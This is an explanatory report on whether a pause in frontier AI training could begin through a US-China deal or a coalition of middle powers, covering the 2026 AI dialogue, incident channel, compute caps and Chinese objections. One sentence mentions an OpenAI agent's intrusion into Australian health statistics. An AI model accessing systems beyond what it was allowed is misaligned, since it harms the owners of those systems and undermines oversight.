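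Leaving a violation unanswered carries a risk of war too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the danger that rivals will start a preventive war because they fear the United States would use powerful AI to threaten their survival. But a government would risk its own cities to stop another country's training run only if it was convinced that the project was real and extremely dangerous. The commentary on the *If Anyone Builds It* draft compares the danger of a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to a "mass thermonuclear exchange". If most governments think this comparison is exaggerated, a nuclear-armed violator can expect them to go no further than sanctions.

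## Could a pause start with the United States and China, or with a coalition of other states?

No other government could easily force the United States or China to stop frontier training, so a lasting pause needs both to agree. They could start with a deal between themselves, or other countries could stop first and try to persuade them to join. By the end of 2026, the two governments had agreed to talk about AI risks but not to slow down. Groups of smaller countries had called for stronger oversight, but none had promised a halt.

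### What a deal between two governments would cover

American and Chinese companies run nearly all the leading laboratories, and the two countries hold roughly 90 per cent of the compute behind the leading AI systems. Two governments can also agree on a text faster than the 193 members of the United Nations can. An American president can make a political promise to another government without the Senate's consent. But the next president can drop it, and Congress might have to pass a law before officials could stop a company's training run.

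The United States and the Soviet Union made a two-country deal to limit nuclear missiles in May 1972, while American forces were still fighting in Vietnam. For five years, neither side would build more launchers for land-based long-range missiles, and both would cap the number on submarines. Each checked the other by satellite. Britain, France and China also had nuclear missiles but stayed outside the deal. The deal did not limit warheads, so both sides put more of them on each missile. An AI deal that limited only what satellites can see could likewise lead both sides to expand what it left unlimited.

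If a tenth of the roughly 23 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 were outside the United States and China, that would be 2.3 million. A project that gathered a tenth of those could complete 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest training runs so far, in 13 days. American cloud companies own many of the chips abroad, and American law could cover those. It would not cover a French company such as Mistral AI, or a Gulf state that had bought its own chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that a third country would take a couple of years to catch up, so the two countries could pause alone for roughly that long at most.

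### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and later that year their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, formal talks stopped for two years after the Geneva meeting. They resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, where the two leaders agreed to a dialogue between their governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Officials held the first session in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

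Xi's state visit to Washington that month produced a more formal agreement. Each government published its own text, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | The White House | The Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
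| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Neither passage mentions a pause or a slower pace. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text kept "AI", but this may not matter much, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Negotiators would need a shared definition to restrict superintelligence in the narrower sense.

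EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public documents on the incident channel do not specify who would staff it, which incidents the two sides must report, or what should happen after a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Washington and Beijing have not said whether an accident like the OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australian health statistics would count as a reportable incident, and a channel between only those two governments would not have warned Australia.

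A communication channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November round to cover incident alerts, checks on advanced systems before release, and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary did not list the last two. EconoTimes reports that the governments had not announced a date by 17 November. It is unclear whether the round took place, and no public result had emerged by early December.

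Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on basic safety rules but gives no details. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention the agreement. It says Xi called for coordination on AI security risks and Trump called for cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The reported agreement is therefore weak evidence of progress. The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

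These steps might still matter later, because officials who already know one another could negotiate faster after an accident. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, who sees the new working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". But the AI dialogue began inside trade talks, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it.

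### What Washington wants

EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises Trump's speech in Shenzhen as opposing global rules that could "control or stifle" AI. He also said AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. A deal with Xi alone would avoid Trump's objection to international oversight, but not his administration's objection to slowing down.

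The American government has narrower reasons to talk. In May, Bessent said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", according to aisafetychina. The United States and the Soviet Union shared a similar interest in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which mostly restrained other countries. Stopping the spread of powerful models would be awkward for China, because its companies publish many of the best open-weight models. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials said another reason to talk is that it could show Washington how far China has advanced and where it is vulnerable. China might share less if it thought this was the main purpose.

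Export controls, however, strain relations between the two countries. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes new friction over American limits on advanced AI chips just before the November meeting. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new limits could test the truce between the United States and China. Washington could offer to loosen the controls as part of a deal, for example by letting China buy more chips for data centres that inspectors may visit. But if the deal then collapsed, China would have more compute to race with.

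The other quarrel is over distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials have defended distillation to the Americans as a standard technique. One American official called it the main reason China was closing the gap, while people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several.

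If the official is right, an American pause would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have no newer American models to learn from. That would make a pause less risky for Washington. But Washington would also have an alternative that requires less sacrifice, which is to keep racing and try to cut off Chinese companies' access to American models.

### How Beijing reads the calls for a pause

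Xi's public statements address control of AI, not the speed of its development. In Shenzhen he said AI must always remain under human control, and in July he called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai. A government can hold both views while it trains larger models. When the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed the dialogue in May, he said the two countries should promote the development of AI as well as improve its governance. The ministry later called the talks an "important pathway" for advancing the technology, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

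Chinese scholars have been more direct. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) gives several reasons to distrust the company's June proposal:

- **Money.** Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days earlier, after investors valued it at $965 billion. Its evidence of danger also advertised its technical lead.
- **Verification.** Companies can train models in private data centres and go on improving them after saying they have stopped.
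- **Speed and coverage.** Developers would release several new generations of models while diplomats negotiated, and thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups would remain outside.
- **Military use.** Anthropic refuses to let its models carry out mass surveillance of Americans or run fully autonomous weapons. The Fudan scholars say this mainly protects the American public, while the company helps American intelligence agencies with cyber operations against others.

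Anthropic's motives do not show whether a pause is needed, and most of those start-ups and universities could not afford a frontier training run. The military objection is harder to answer, because the Chinese government would see a pause that stopped companies but exempted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies as a plan to keep American military AI ahead.

Researchers at the same university are more hopeful about talks between governments. A Fudan University (2026) analysis of the May summit described the long-term prospects for cooperation as promising. In another commentary, Fudan researchers found no easing of the rivalry in chips, frontier models or compute, but thought both governments still saw practical value in staying in contact.

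Other commentators think the United States is negotiating from weakness. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and analysts said the Trump administration wanted the September talks because it feared losing its lead, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also expected that further export controls would make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. A government that believed this would have little reason to accept a pause soon, because it would expect better terms later.

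History adds to the suspicion. Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, said in September that China had missed the industrial revolution and suffered more than a century of humiliation and unequal treaties as a result. He said it has "absolutely no intention of missing it again", Garekar reports. Chinese critics could easily describe an agreement that left the United States permanently ahead as another unequal treaty.

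Public statements and university papers suggest that China would reject terms that preserved the American lead, however dangerous it thought frontier AI was. They cannot show what Xi would accept in private.

### Smaller first steps

The United States and China could begin with measures short of a pause. These options differ in how much they would slow AI development and how easily each government could check that the other was complying.

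| First step | Effect on frontier training | How each side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | None | Compare warnings with its own intelligence |
| Exchange of safety information | None directly | Try the other side's methods itself |
| Ban on one use, such as designing biological weapons | None | Mostly through spies and informants |
| Cap on new data centres | Slows it | Satellites, chip records and visits |
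| Common limit on training runs | Stops runs above the limit | Inspectors and monitoring devices |

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting by sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Amodei proposed to the Security Council a ban on biological weapons work. Either step could build trust without showing whether the United States and China were willing to give up an advantage.

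The cap on data centres proposed in *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* would start with the United States and China. Each country would declare its gigawatt-scale sites, account for its processors and memory, and admit inspectors at short notice. The post argues that both countries would gain. Businesses will need years to absorb what existing models can do, so AI companies could earn money from those models before spending more on new ones. China would have time to build up demand at home and rely less on exports, and the United States could fix its energy supply. The post predicts that share prices would fall, but argues that a fall now would be safer than a larger crash later.

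Even so, each company would gain most if only its rivals stopped building, so governments would have to enforce the cap. The cap would also leave plenty of room for larger models. A tenth of the chips that existed at the end of 2025, working together, could complete a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly a hundred times the size of the largest so far, in about four months. If the cap limited only electricity, owners could also refit existing sites with more efficient chips. That would raise their compute about fivefold if Nvidia's figures for its Rubin design are right. At present growth rates, total compute would rise about 16-fold in two years, so the cap would slow AI considerably without pausing it.

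Dividing the allowance would be difficult. Suppose the United States has ten units of capacity and China has one. A freeze would preserve the ten-to-one American lead. Letting each country add one unit a year would reduce the ratio to 13 to 4 after three years, so Washington would be giving up much of its relative lead. Measuring capacity in gigawatts would complicate this further, because Chinese chips do less work for the same electricity. The naval treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of warships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each, and Japanese resentment of the lower figure contributed to Japan's withdrawal.

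### A coalition that stops first

Other countries could start a pause without waiting for the United States and China. In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori of ControlAI and three colleagues propose a coalition of middle powers, which are countries that have large economies or important industries but are not superpowers. They argue that middle powers lose no matter who wins the race to superintelligence, because a winner could dominate them and a loss of control over the AI could kill everyone.

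Under their plan, members would ban the development of superintelligence at home and check one another's compliance. They would also restrict trade with countries that continued development. As more countries joined, staying outside would become more expensive, until even a superpower might prefer to join.

No government has adopted the plan. The countries that signed the Paris Declaration or the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI could be a starting point, but neither text commits them to a halt.

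#### What the members could withhold

Middle powers make much of what an AI laboratory needs. Dutch companies supply the machines that make advanced chips, Taiwanese companies supply the processors, South Korean companies supply the memory, and Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals used in chipmaking. Countries could also refuse to host data centres or close their markets to models from laboratories that did not pause.

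The first signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call included the Netherlands but not Japan or South Korea, and Taiwan could not sign as a UN member. A coalition without Taiwan and South Korea could not quickly stop the supply of new chips. If the Netherlands alone withheld chipmaking machines, factories could keep using the ones they had, although these would become less reliable without Dutch spare parts and engineers. Cutting off new chips or machines would not switch off the chips already in American or Chinese data centres.

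#### What the members could offer

A coalition of other states could make a deal between the United States and China easier to keep. If every other capable country had already promised not to train frontier models, the two would worry less about a third country overtaking them. Coalition members could also provide a neutral place to run tests and inspectors whom both sides might trust more than each other's.

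A coalition of other states could build the inspection system before the United States and China joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until the United States, China and several other countries ratify it, and they have not. Its organisation still runs more than 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. A coalition could likewise develop chip registers and monitoring devices and test them in its own data centres.

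Members could make their own halt take effect only when the United States and China accepted the same limit. A conditional promise would require little of them and might persuade more countries to sign, but it would put less pressure on the superpowers. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* instead suggests encouraging other countries to join an American and Chinese deal by letting them build more data centres to serve their own people.

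According to Garekar, Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that a lasting system must give every state a meaningful stake, not only those with the best models or the most money. In his speech, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, asked for a common legal framework. Many governments might join a coalition as much to gain access to AI as to restrain it, so its founders would have to decide how much access to promise.

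### Small shares of compute and the risk of retaliation

If every country except the United States and China paused frontier AI development, about 90 per cent of the compute behind leading AI systems would be unaffected. A ban by countries without the technology may have little direct effect. For example, 122 states voted in 2017 to adopt a treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

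The coalition's members would also depend on the countries they were trying to pressure. Many members use American cloud services and models, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that the US government can cut off foreign users within hours. Many also rely on American military protection. Even ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, depends on the United States, because it develops part of the machines' light source at a subsidiary in San Diego.

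Both superpowers have punished middle powers for much less. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That autumn the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory, and European carmakers began to run short of chips. In November the Netherlands suspended the order it had used to take control.

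A larger group of states can better resist American pressure. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland. The European Union prepared to retaliate, and Trump withdrew the threat within days. Falling share prices and talks within NATO may have mattered as much as European unity. The episode is also only modestly encouraging because giving up frontier AI would be a much bigger sacrifice for the United States than giving up those tariffs.

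A coalition would be more useful for preparing a pause and preventing other countries from undermining it than for forcing one on the United States and China. It would have more influence if one of them was already inclined to stop. The United States, for instance, might accept a limit more readily if its allies had promised to support the same penalties against China.

### Is it too late for a halt?

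Balakrishnan doubts that any of these routes will lead to a halt. He told the General Assembly that "the genie is already out of the bottle", and blamed the rivalry between the superpowers and the money that companies can make from frontier models. He compared AI to a fast car, which needs good brakes and shared traffic rules as well as a powerful engine. He said such rules would let countries move faster and with more confidence.

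Events support much of this. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 without publicly discussing a halt, and investors have put enormous sums into companies whose value depends on better models. Singapore is a small trading country on good terms with both powers, and its foreign minister has no obvious reason to exaggerate how determined they are to race.

Andrea Miotti of ControlAI disagrees. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published three days before Balakrishnan's speech, argues that governments should ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning. It is also not entirely too late to control the technology, because a halt would apply to models that do not exist yet, and developers still need large data centres to train those.

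Balakrishnan's two reasons also concern what governments and companies want, which can change. The United States and the Soviet Union were also rivals when they limited their missiles in 1972. A serious accident or a fall in the value of AI companies might change opinion in Washington and Beijing. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* adds that many Americans on both the left and the right already oppose new data centres. Even so, the two governments may not change their minds in time.

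A pause also has a technical deadline. If better algorithms eventually let one consumer chip train a dangerous model, as Barnett warns, inspectors will have too many chips to watch, and it will then be too late for a halt. If Amodei is right that 2023 was too early for a pause, and Balakrishnan is right that 2026 is too late, the right time fell somewhere between those years and has already passed.

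Balakrishnan's alternative would still leave governments better prepared if they later decided on a halt, because officials enforcing it would also need rigorous tests and ways to intervene when AI systems misbehave.
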